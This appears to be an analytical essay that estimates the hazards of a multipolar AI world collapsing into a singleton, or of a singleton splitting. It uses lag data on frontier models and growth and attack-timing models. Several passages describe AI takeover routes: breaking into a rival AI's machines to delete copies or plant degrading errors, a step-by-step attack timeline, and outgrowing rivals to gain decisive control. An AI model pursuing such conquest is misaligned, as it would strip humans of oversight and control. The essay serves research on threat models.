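# When one AI would conquer its rivals and when a dominant AI would split: estimating whether a singleton can be avoided

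## What counts as one AI, as several, and as a conquest

A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. In a multipolar world, several agents each hold power that none of the others can take away at will. Writers on the long-term future of AI use these terms for the two broad ways power could settle once AI systems outdo people at research, planning and conflict. The world could also move from one arrangement to the other if one of several powerful AIs gained control over the rest, or if an AI in sole control later broke up into rivals.

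Estimating whether the world can avoid a singleton requires two hazards, one for a multipolar world collapsing into a singleton and one for a singleton splitting. A hazard is the chance that a change happens in a given period if it has not happened before. Suppose that the hazard of collapse is one per cent per century and that singletons never split. After 69 centuries a singleton is more likely than not, and its probability keeps rising towards certainty. A smaller hazard only postpones this, unless it falls towards zero over time. If singletons do split, the answer depends on how the two hazards compare.

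The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety research, asked in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* which multipolar scenarios would collapse into unipolar ones (singletons), "or vice versa". AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, held a workshop on multipolar scenarios with the economist Robin Hanson on 26 January 2015. The resulting *List of multipolar research projects* includes a project to identify what might tip the world between the two outcomes. AI Impacts did not label this project "concrete", its term for projects that were more likely to come with specific questions and a workable method.

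### The agency at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton by two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also included cases with no ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same values, together they would be a singleton. So would a world under a single self-enforcing moral code, provided the code prescribed enough to produce coordinated action, which means that a strong enough treaty order could count as well. People care about whether a singleton forms because it could stop arms races and other coordination failures that independent powers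 may be unable to stop, but a singleton that goes bad would ruin a whole civilisation.

Whether something counts as a singleton depends on the region considered. Bostrom allowed that one universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart to affect one another, and he did not count a government of the whole Earth as a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. Anyone making an estimate therefore has to choose a region at the start, whether that is the Earth or everywhere ships from Earth could reach, and use the same region throughout.

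If a singleton can by definition prevent every internal threat, then no singleton ever splits, because a world order that did split would turn out never to have been one. The hazard of splitting would be zero whatever the facts. Tying the definition to a date avoids this problem. A singleton is then an agency that can put down any threat to its supremacy on that date, and whether it still can a thousand years later remains open. An estimator can detect the problem by trying to describe an event that would count as a singleton splitting and finding that none qualifies.

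A multipolar world, as defined above, need not have many agents or equal ones. Grace (2015), in *Event*, the announcement of the AI Impacts workshop, described a society with a large number of similarly influential agents. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, separates an oligopoly of a few AIs from a "fully diluted" world of almost infinitely many. Game theory suits the oligopoly, and the large-population models of economics and evolution suit the diluted world.

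*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) distinguishes two scenarios that are both multipolar in the sense used so far but differ in their risk of collapse into a singleton. In its multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible, but treaties, politics or interactions among the AIs keep any agent from becoming one. A shift in power can end this scenario at any time. In its ecosystem scenario, machine intelligence reaches a limit before any agent can dominate, and many interdependent agents coexist, safe from conquest for as long as the limit holds.

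### Many copies, one AI

Counting AIs is harder than counting states because software can copy itself. An AI might start 20 copies of itself to run its large projects. Each copy might start 20 more to run parts of its project, and each of those another 20 for single tasks. Including the original, that makes 8,421 running programs on four levels. The programs hold different information, most of them never exchange a message, and some may compete for the same machines. They are still one agent as long as they all pursue the goals set at the top. Such an AI, whose many copies or subordinate agents act under one top-level set of goals, is a hierarchical AI.

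Shared code would be a poor way to decide what counts as one AI. Millidge points out that AIs could exchange parts of their minds, such as weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), much as bacteria swap genes. Two rivals might then share most of their weights, while a single hierarchical AI might use subordinates with quite different designs. Takahashi places an agent's boundary at the sensors and actuators it controls, the devices through which it perceives and acts. This works well until a distant copy stops obeying, because control of the copy's devices is then in doubt.

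In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman (2016) assumed that agents with the same utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the agent prefers them) would coordinate well enough to count as a single agent. This is a sensible starting point, and it fits the hierarchical AI. But by this standard the copies are one agent only while their goals stay the same, and we can't take that for granted over thousands of years.

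### AIs under a binding agreement

Owen Cotton-Barratt showed in a comment on Hoffman's essay that goals alone do not settle whether a world is a singleton. He would have counted "cooperative singletons" as singletons. These are worlds that act in a consistently unified way because actors with originally different goals cooperate closely enough. It was unclear whether Hoffman's scheme classed them as singletons or as stable multipolar worlds. Hoffman replied that the line was "a bit blurry" and called this a major weakness in his attempt to partition the possibilities cleanly.

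His reply describes two cases. In one, most of the AIs agree to share power and together design an oversight system that can take over any of them at will but does nothing except enforce the agreement. In the other, the AIs spread outwards to unclaimed resources and trade when opportunities arise, and they never build an enforcer because it would take more resources up front than the occasional fight. Hoffman called the second world "essentially multipolar". The two might look alike from day to day, with much trade and little war, but only the first has a system that can take over an AI that stops cooperating.

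This suggests a test for any group of AIs: whether each part could leave and survive if it came to want something different from the rest. Leaving means no longer following the common decisions. Surviving means keeping enough machines and security to go on pursuing its own goals, despite whatever the rest would do in response. Combining this test with the question of whether the parts share goals gives four cases.

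| | No part could leave and survive | Some part could leave and survive |
|---|---|---|
| **The parts share their top-level goals** | One AI. Example: a hierarchical AI whose copies all run on machines that the top level can switch off. | One AI while the goals stay the same. Example: a hierarchical AI with self-sufficient copies far away. |
| **The parts have different goals** | One agency with internal diversity. Example: AIs under an oversight system that can take over any of them. | Several AIs. Example: AIs that trade and keep treaties because it suits them. |

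Bostrom's world of converged values belongs in the upper right cell. Its cultures could separate and survive but don't want to, so nothing would hold this singleton together if their values diverged.

A harder case comes from Hoffman's exchange with another commenter, Jessica Taylor. A few large AIs or firms rent out weaker assistant AIs to people. Any one of the large players could gain by turning all its resources over to a single optimiser, but the assistants that the others run would notice and jointly block the attempt. The description doesn't imply that the offender would lose what it already had. It would survive without growing, so these count as several AIs in a balance of power. They would count as one agency if a standing arrangement would also seize the offender's machines, with no fresh bargaining among the others. The bargaining matters because almost any single power would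 lose if all the others united against it, so the test has to depend on whether they actually would.

The estimator must still choose how long a part must last to count as surviving, and how likely that must be. A workable choice is a better than even chance of still holding most of its machines a year later. Whatever the choice, testing the parts one at a time can mislead. Suppose a singleton has 30 parts, each with a one in ten chance of surviving if it leaves. Every part fails the test, but if all 30 tried to leave and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would survive is about 96 per cent. The chances may well not be independent, since one enforcement system probably works against all the parts or against none. The estimator should therefore consider a general revolt as well as a single desertion.

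### Conquest, merger, outgrowing and fragmentation

Once we can count agents, we can define the changes between the two kinds of world as specific events. A conquest takes place when one AI permanently disables or takes over another without its consent. Millidge imagines a leading AI that breaks into a competitor's computers and either deletes every copy of the rival system or plants small errors that quietly degrade it. Deleting every copy is a conquest if the rival cannot rebuild. Errors that delay the rival by six months are sabotage, and the estimate should count them as a longer lead for the attacker.

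In a merger, two or more AIs agree to be replaced or governed by one agent that serves a compromise between their goals. Surrender on terms lies between merger and conquest. Hoffman describes a loser that holds 30 per cent of the pair's combined resources and a winner that changes its own goals so that it spends between zero and 30 per cent of those resources on what the loser wanted. If the winner spends nothing on the loser's goals, this is a conquest without fighting. It is a merger if the loser gets a share above zero that the winner cannot later cancel, even if the loser signed under threat.

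A singleton can also arise without attack or agreement, when one AI outgrows the rest. This happens once the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it take complete control of the world. Takahashi defines this more precisely as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by opponents. The others then keep their power only because the leader allows it, so a singleton exists even if the leader never acts against them. But if one AI has 99 per cent of the world's computers and the owner of the remaining one per cent can hold out against it, the world is still multipolar.

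Fragmentation is the opposite change, in which a singleton breaks into several agents, none of which can control the others. Disagreement inside a singleton is not enough. Bostrom stressed that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might even create variety on purpose if that served its goals. A singleton fragments when it moves into the lower right-hand cell of the table. This can happen because the goals of self-sufficient copies drift apart, or because parts that already disagree become able to defend themselves. A colony that escapes beyond all contact also counts as fragmentation, although Bostrom's definition would then allow two singletons where there had been one.

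In an invented example, five AIs with different goals, A, B, C, D and E, hold 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 per cent of the world's computing power. D draws its electricity from plants that A controls, and A can cut it off. B and C have built a joint monitor that can shut down either of them. E is small, but nobody else can reach its machines. There are five AIs by ownership but only three by the test: A with D (52 per cent), B with C (40 per cent), and E. A controls more than half of the total but is still not a singleton. If the monitor could only stop trade between B and C, either could leave and survive, and the count would rise to four. The count depends on who can switch off whom, whatever their shares of computing power, so an estimator needs to find out who has that ability.

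If B and C later dissolved their pact, that would not be a fragmentation either, since they were never a singleton. It is a mistake to use a looser standard for counting singletons that form than for counting singletons that end. Someone who records a worldwide pact as a singleton, then decides when it falls apart that it was only an agreement, will overstate the hazard of collapse into a singleton and understate the hazard of splitting. Their tally will show that singletons have formed and none has ended, even though the world is multipolar.

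### The claim that singletons last

Hoffman wrote that multipolar situations can become singletons "but singletons are always stable", because an established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress any similarly powerful agent. Bostrom said only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies developed in the right way. Hoffman's argument is good for newcomers but weaker for the singleton's own copies, because he assumed that agents with the same utility function act as one, which leaves out the possibility that their goals diverge. If his claim survives testing, the hazard of splitting is zero and only the hazard of collapse matters.

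In a multipolar world, the estimate depends first on how far ahead the leading AI is, whether its lead is growing, and whether such a lead is enough to disable a rival. The next questions are about the AIs' choices, which are whether attacking benefits the attacker, whether weaker AIs join forces, what repeated contests lead to, and whether rivals merge or keep agreements instead of fighting. In a world that already has a singleton, the estimate depends on whether the singleton's parts keep the same goals and whether size and distance weaken central control. The last step is to combine the answers into the two hazards and work out what they imply over long periods.

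## How far ahead the leading AI is and whether its lead grows

An AI can be ahead in time, capability or resources. Its lead in time, or lag time, is how long the second AI will need to reach the leader's current level. This limits how long the leader can act before a rival has the same abilities. A lead in capability is the difference between what the two can do today, usually measured in points on a test, and it affects what the leader could do to the rival in the meantime. A lead in resources is an advantage in chips, electricity, money, data or staff, and it affects whether the other two leads will last.

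These measures often disagree. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training took about 5.0 × 10^26 operations for Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5, though it labels both figures speculative. If these figures are right, training Grok 4 took over seven times as much computation. Yet GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, while Grok 4 scored 147.1.

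A developer can also trail the leader by weeks while nearly matching its capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026 and scored 161.3. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June with 161.0. The capability gap that day was 0.3 points, far too small to trust because the error interval around each score is more than ten points wide. But as far as outsiders could see, Anthropic's lag time was 47 days, the time between the two releases.

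### Leads from 2023 to mid-2026

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year. The next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* (2026). The count runs to about the end of June, since *The Epoch Brief* (2026) published the GPT-4 finding on 8 July.

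The seven-week median measures how long a model stays at the top, not how far its developer is ahead of rivals. A company can overtake its own model, as OpenAI did when GPT-5.5 Pro passed GPT-5.4 Pro exactly seven weeks after the older model came out. A company that did this every seven weeks could stay a year ahead of every rival, and the median would still be seven weeks. A model could also hold the top for a year with a competitor only one point behind throughout.

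Most direct estimates of lag compare groups of models, such as open-weight models, whose learned numbers anyone can download, and closed models, which only their developers can run. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months, or about 7 points. The gap between the United States and China is wider. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

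The frontier's average rate of progress is only a rough guide for converting points into months. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before. At that rate, a gap of 8 points should take more than six months to close, but the measured lag was four months. The frontier advances in jumps, and it was also moving faster than its average. The top score rose 6.6 points between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, a pace of 18 points a year.

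The estimated lag depends even more on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model released on 16 June 2026, 3.4 months behind closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on the ECI. The first closed model to exceed that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, which makes the lag about seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also puts open models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, show a gap nearly twice as large as public ones do. The lag is therefore better entered as a range, perhaps three to eight months, than as a single figure of four months.

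The size of the lead also depends on which AIs count as separate agents. If each American company's AI is a separate agent, the leader's nearest rival was only weeks behind in mid-2026. If the United States government put all the country's laboratories under one command, their AIs might count as one agent by the test of whether a part could leave and survive. The nearest rival would then be Chinese, and the lead would grow from weeks to about seven months even though no model had improved.

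### The growth law

A simple growth law shows when a lead widens by itself. Let A be an AI's capability, and suppose that its rate of improvement is proportional to A raised to a power b:

dA/dt = k × A^b

The exponent b measures how strongly capability feeds back into further improvement, and the rate constant k covers everything else that affects speed, such as the supply of chips. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(b−1). When b is above 1, the more capable AI has the higher percentage growth, so the ratio between leader and follower rises. When b equals 1, both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays constant. When b is below 1, the follower grows faster in percentage terms and the ratio falls towards 1.

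Suppose the leader starts at 1.1 and the follower at 1.0, both with a rate constant of 1. If b = 2, an AI that starts at A₀ reaches A₀/(1 − A₀t) at time t. At time 0.9 the leader is at 1.1/0.01 = 110 and the follower is at 1/0.1 = 10, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to 11. If b = 1, the ratio stays at 1.1. If b = 0.5, it falls to about 1.02 by time 10.

| Exponent b | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Difference | Lag time |
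|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 | 100 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 1.1 | 2,203 | 0.095 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.02 | 0.59 | 0.098 |

Whether the lead is growing depends on whether it is measured as a time lag, a ratio or a difference. The lag times in the table stay constant because both AIs move along the same curve, with the follower reaching each point a fixed time after the leader. A lead can therefore stay at four months while the ratio grows tenfold. In the bottom row, the ratio shrinks even though the difference grows from 0.1 to 0.59.

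The ratio also depends on the scale, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) illustrates with chess. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which the same progress is exponential. Similarly, a steady gain of 15 ECI points a year means b = 0 if points are the right unit, but would mean b = 1 if every 10 points doubled an AI's output of useful research. Lag time is the safest measure to carry forward because it depends only on when each AI passed a given level, which rescaling doesn't change.

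Unequal rate constants affect the lead whatever the exponent. With b = 1, a leader with k = 1.1 doubles its ratio to a follower with k = 1.0 about every seven units of time. A follower with k = 1.05 catches up with a leader with k = 1.0 after 1.9 units. An advantage of a few per cent in chips or methods can therefore outweigh the head start, if it lasts.

### Generation time

The growth law treats improvement as continuous, but an AI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time. In the continuous version with b = 2, the leader's capability goes to infinity at about time 0.91. If each generation instead adds the square of its own capability in a single step, the leader goes from 1.1 to 2.31, 7.65, 66 and 4,437, while the follower goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. After four generations, the ratio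 of the leader's capability to the follower's has risen from 1.1 to about 2.5, which is a large gain but far from infinite.

Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if infinitely many generations fit into that time. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all fit into two years. Shrinking generation times aren't always enough, though. If the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so capability never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can push generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He expects faster-than-exponential growth to be a more common outcome, but only until generation times stop shrinking.

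In a contest between AIs, a lead is best measured by the number of generations that fit into the lag. Suppose each generation multiplies capability by 1.5 and the follower is four months behind. If a generation takes four months, the leader is 1.5 times as capable. If it takes one month, the leader is about five times as capable, and if it takes half a month, about 26 times. Millidge estimated that, as of January 2026, training a successor took three to six months. At that pace, a four-month lead is about one generation.

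Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual acceleration could let one project win, because a lead of fixed length represents more progress when progress is faster. If AI sped up research tenfold, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. But this conclusion depends heavily on whether rivals can use the leader's AI. The 40-month figure assumes that the follower's research speeds up only once its own AI reaches the necessary level. If the follower can use the leader's AI from the day it appears, both speed up together, and a four-month lag shrinks to about 12 days.

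In Ord's most plausible path for an explosion, capability first grows exponentially at a human pace, then speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, then grows exponentially at a machine pace, and finally levels off. If two AIs followed this path four months apart, the ratio of their capabilities would grow during the acceleration and hold steady during the fast exponential phase. The follower would catch up as the leader levelled off. A leader that wanted to dominate would have to act before then, unless its ceiling were higher than its rival's. It might be, since Ord lists hardware, algorithms and training data among the limits that could stop an explosion early.

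### Whether AI research feeds on itself

Companies and investors are already planning for the possibility that AI will improve itself. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue this. The funding reflects what investors hope for and is not evidence about the exponent.

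AI already does some AI research, though it is hard to tell how much this speeds up progress. AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices and have run experiments to improve other AI systems, which Ord counts as minor cases of partial automation. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, but the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If writing code took 40 per cent of research time and AI cut this to nothing, research would go about 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent of the work would take as long as before.

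What would push b above 1? Ord sets out a model, used by Davidson and colleagues, that starts from an equation for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the computational efficiency of AI, L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort, which keeps twice as many researchers from producing twice as much. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Once AIs can do research as well as people, labour equals the available computing power C times A. Replacing L with C × A gives A an exponent of b = 1 + λ − β. This is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, meaning the gain from extra AI labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If λ = 0.7, leads widen when β = 0.4 (b = 1.3) and narrow when β = 0.9 (b = 0.8).

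Millidge leans towards the view that the lead will narrow. According to scaling laws, which relate a model's training error to the resources used to train it, resources must double for each equal reduction in error. Algorithms have improved by a roughly constant percentage a year while the field has grown quickly, perhaps exponentially, so each additional researcher seems to achieve less. Expanding electricity supply, chip production and data centres also takes months or years, even for a very capable AI.

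Millidge thought Moore's law, the long exponential rise in computing power, might be an exception, because he believed that the hardware industry's investment and staff had not grown exponentially throughout. Ord holds that Moore's law has needed ever more labour and capital, which makes it a much weaker exception. The scaling laws are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because training error is another scale with arbitrary units, and a small reduction in error could bring a large gain in research ability. Falling output per researcher is also compatible with b above 1 if AI labour grows fast enough, as the comparison of λ with β shows.

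If the leader's AI were already speeding up its research substantially, and b were above 1, leading models should be staying on top for longer. Instead, their time on top has shortened from a year to about seven weeks, even as the pace of overall progress nearly doubled. Epoch AI notes that the faster progress roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Both changes could have happened without AI doing the research.

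The evidence to mid-2026 suggests that a lead doesn't keep growing by itself. But that evidence comes from a period when people still directed most of the research, and λ and β would determine the course of the race only after AIs had taken over that work. Even then, noisy measurements near b = 1 would not show whether a lead would keep growing. It is sensible to give some weight to both possibilities and to track the generation time, which Ord suggests regulators could require companies to report.

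### What closes a lead and what widens it

So far each AI has improved only through its own ability. In *Paths to singleton*, Hoffman contrasted two economies that differ on this point. In one, AI is a traded technology. Developers sell new algorithms as soon as they have them because selling earns the most money, and anyone with capital can buy what the leader has. Power then concentrates only as wealth does, which favours a multipolar world. In the other, AI is a private factor of production, so the best methods stay inside the project that found them and rivals have to rediscover them.

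A project may not be able to keep its lead just by keeping its algorithms secret. It may still earn the most by renting out its AI, and a rich rival can then use the rented AI to build its own. The rival can also train a model on the stronger AI's answers, a method called distillation. Secrets also leak, and reproducing something known to be possible is often quicker than exploring at random. Staff carry knowledge when they change employers. Axios reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, moved to OpenAI to lead its work on self-improvement.

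An invented example shows how much these channels can matter. Suppose the leader gains 15 ECI points a year, while the follower gains 9 from its own research plus 0.75 from copying for each point it is behind. The gap then settles at 8 points, where copying adds 6 points a year and the follower gains 15 in total, as the leader does. If the leader halved the copying rate by renting out its AI less and guarding its methods better, the gap would grow to 16 points, more than a year of progress. A steady gap like the one between open and closed models may therefore depend on today's openness, and it could widen soon after the leading companies became less open.

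Hoffman described how such a change might happen. A project that has been maximising its profits could turn all its AI's work over to improving the AI. It would lose revenue, but it might pull ahead for long enough to become a singleton. A project still seeking profit could do the same if investing in intelligence kept paying better than anything else and the leading projects had become large relative to the capital available to borrow. Signs of the change might include a company withdrawing products that still sold well, or keeping its best model for its own researchers.

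Discovery Loop, a company that plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI architectures, is an example of a private factor of production, but it depends on Google for backing and computing power. A supplier that serves several competitors narrows the gaps between them, since each can buy the same new chips, while a supplier that favours one competitor widens them. In the model with λ = 0.7, an AI with twice its rival's computing power and equal efficiency improves 1.6 times as fast. Because new data centres take years to build, whoever holds most of the chips when research becomes automatic is likely to keep that advantage through the decisive months. The same delay would hurt small leaders, which could not buy enough chips in time.

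The leading project has an advantage in recruiting for as long as people do the research. Good researchers often want to work with one another on the most advanced project, so an early success can attract the staff who produce the next one. Hoffman pointed out that this advantage is hard to combine with total secrecy, since people must know about a project before they can admire it.

### Winning by growth alone

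If b stays above 1 for long enough and rivals can't copy the leader, it may come to dominate without attacking anyone. In the example with b = 2, the leader's share of the combined capability rises from 52 per cent at the start to 92 per cent at time 0.9 and 99 per cent at about 0.908. Researchers at Forethought, which published Ord's paper, have examined whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world in this way after developing AI that can do all human work. Countries that all grow exponentially at the same rate keep their shares of the world economy, but if growth rates rise with size, a country that starts modestly ahead can end up with nearly all of it.

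A large share of output, like a large share of computing power, does not by itself give the leader control. To outgrow its rivals, the leader must also keep finding energy, materials and land, some of which its rivals own. They could refuse to sell, or charge enough to capture part of the growth. Outgrowing is most plausible where resources are unclaimed, and where rivals sell theirs cheaply because they don't foresee how the leader will use them.

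Easier internal coordination could give a large AI another advantage. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai observed that many industries reward size, but companies stop growing because the difficulty of coordinating people with different interests grows faster than their number. Copies of one AI that all serve the same goals would avoid most of that difficulty. Suppose an organisation of n workers produces n units and loses 0.0005 × n² of them to internal friction. Its best size is 1,000 workers. If friction falls to a hundredth of that, the best size becomes 100,000, so an organisation of the old best size could absorb 99 others like it and gain output from each.

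In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman made a related argument about brain emulations, which are computer programs that reproduce particular human minds. An employer could train one emulation in a skill and then copy it many times. Competition would favour groups of copies whose members were willing to be shut down or reset when this served the group. Shulman called these groups superorganisms. They could use their members in ways that no human organisation could, and they would have less to fear from disloyalty.

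Both arguments favour larger AIs, not the first AI as such, because rivals can copy themselves too. If a group with twice the machines gets more than twice the work out of them, b rises and a leader in resources can extend its lead more easily. This effect lasts only while the copies keep the same goals. It is also smaller if much of the inefficiency in large organisations comes from moving information around, because shared goals don't remove that.

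### Hidden models and saturated tests

Published measurements cover the models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI score, and its list includes an unreleased Google DeepMind system, the AI Co-Mathematician, without a score. Some models are used well before their release. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before it was available to the public.

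The gap between release dates can understate or overstate the leader's true lead. Suppose a follower's public model matches the leader's four months later. If the leader had used its model internally for six months before release and the follower for only one, the true lag is nine months. If the follower had held its model back for six months and the leader for one, the follower was a month ahead. Release dates are therefore a poor guide to when one AI could act against another. An estimator should ask when each developer first had its model working, and should widen the range if developers won't say. A new release far above the trend suggests that its developer was further ahead than it seemed.

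Old benchmarks mislead in a different way, by making the leader's advantage look small. When a follower solves 96 per cent of the tasks on a test and the leader 98, they look almost equal, but the follower fails twice as often. If a long project fails at the first uncorrected mistake, the leader gets twice as far on average. Scores can approach the maximum quickly. On the furniture test, the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. When the gap between two AIs closes on an old test but stays open on a harder one, the old test has probably become too easy to show the difference.

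## Whether a lead is enough to disable a rival

A lead of four months matters in a conflict only if the leader can attack before its rival is able to protect itself. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled this race in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they posted to invite comments. No published version seems to have followed. The model has two power-seeking AIs and four lengths of time:

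- Lag time (LT) is how far the second AI trails the first.
- Takeoff time (TT) runs from the moment an AI comes into existence until it pursues its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the leader then needs to prepare and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the follower needs, after its own takeoff, to put a defence in place.

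An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence, so a successful attack is a conquest. A completed defence stops every attack. If we count from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can strike at TT + AT. The follower starts later by the lag time, so its defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, or more simply AT < LT + DT

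Takeoff time delays both AIs equally, so the winner is the same whether takeoff lasts one week or ten years as long as the other three times don't change.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 20, with day 0 at the end of the leader's takeoff. With a lag of 7 days, the follower's defence is ready on day 27, three days before the attack, and the world stays multipolar. With a lag of 60 days, the defence would be ready on day 80, 50 days too late. The follower could also attack, but it starts late, so it wins only if LT + AT is shorter than the leader's defence time. With the 7-day lag, the follower would win only if the leader took more than 37 days to defend itself.

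### When the speed of takeoff matters

The two takeoffs may differ in length. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that making an AI safe could put extra constraints on it and leave it slightly less capable than one without them. If the leader's takeoff lasts 90 days and the follower's lasts 70, the leader loses 20 days of its lead. An estimator can allow for this by measuring the lag between the ends of the two takeoffs, when each AI becomes able to attack or defend.

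Bostrom argued that the shape of takeoff also matters. In his example, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which it drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A leader with a six-month head start becomes strongly superintelligent three months before its rival reaches the crossover. The shape of takeoff makes no difference in the simple timing model, where only the order of the two events matters, not how capable each AI is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that it would matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on relative capability.

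Speed can also change the attack and defence times. If both AIs did everything ten times as fast, the attack in the example would take 3 days and the defence 2. If the lag stayed at 7 days, the defence would not be ready until day 9, so the leader would win a contest it lost at the slower pace. If the lag also shrank tenfold, to 0.7 days, the follower would survive again. Faster AI therefore favours the leader only if the lag shrinks less than the attack time does. How much the lag shrinks depends partly on whether the follower can use the leader's AI for its own research.

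### From orderings to probabilities

An estimator who can't put numbers on the three times may still be able to judge which is longest. The three times can fall in six orders, and the leader is sure to win in four of them.

| Longest time | Orderings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lag | LT > AT > DT and LT > DT > AT | The leader wins, because it attacks before the follower finishes takeoff |
| Defence | DT > AT > LT and DT > LT > AT | The leader wins, and would do so with no lag at all |
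| Attack | AT > LT > DT and AT > DT > LT | The follower survives only if AT is longer than LT + DT |

Adding up the probabilities of the four winning orderings gives a lower bound on the leader's chance of disabling its rival. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give the example of someone who expects a lag of months, an attack time of days and a defence time half as long. This person might assign the four orderings a combined probability of 0.92, which puts the leader's chance between 0.92 and 1. The six orderings aren't equally likely, so having four winning ones doesn't imply a two-thirds chance.

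If we have a distribution for each time, we can calculate the probability that the leader wins. The leader wins when the margin, LT + DT − AT, is above zero. If the three times are independent and normally distributed (following bell curves), the margin is normally distributed too. Its mean is the mean lag plus the mean defence time minus the mean attack time, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the three variances. The values below are illustrative and given in days, with standard deviations in brackets.

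| Lag | Attack | Defence | Margin | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (20) | 30 (10) | 20 (10) | 50 (24.5) | 0.98 |
| 7 (5) | 30 (10) | 20 (10) | −3 (15) | 0.42 |

In the first row, the mean margin is about two standard deviations above zero, so the probability of a positive margin is 0.98 if margins are normally distributed. In the second row, the mean margin is a fifth of a standard deviation below zero.

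The 0.98 depends on the narrow spread of the attack time. Nobody has seen one advanced AI try to destroy another, so nobody knows nearly enough to justify a standard deviation of 10 days. Someone less confident might keep the median at 30 days but give only a two-thirds chance that the attack time lies between 3 and 300 days, with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With the lag and the defence time fixed at their averages, the leader's chance is then about 0.66 for the long lag and 0.48 for the short one. The 0.98 therefore reflects the estimator's confidence about the attack time more than the size of the lead.

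Normal distributions also allow negative times, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say can be ignored unless one needs great precision. But with a lag of 7 days and a standard deviation of 5, there is an 8 per cent chance that the supposed leader is behind. The calculation assumes that attack and defence times are independent, though better tools for finding software flaws would probably shorten both. If the correlation between them is 0.8, the probabilities change from 0.98 to 0.99 and from 0.42 to 0.35.

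To become a singleton, the leader has to disable every rival. If it has a 0.98 chance of disabling each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of disabling all five is about 0.90. If its chance against each is 0.42, its chance of disabling all five is about 0.01. The drop is much smaller if all five run the same vulnerable software. But attacking five targets may take longer than attacking one, because the leader has to divide its resources.

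### Estimating attack and defence times

The best way to estimate an attack time is to list the steps the attacker must take and estimate how long each would take. The 30 days in the example might be 5 days to find flaws in the rival's systems, 10 to locate its copies and backups, 10 to place hidden code on enough of its machines, and 5 to rehearse and strike. The 20 days of defence might be 8 to search for flaws, 7 to repair them and 5 to set up isolated backups.

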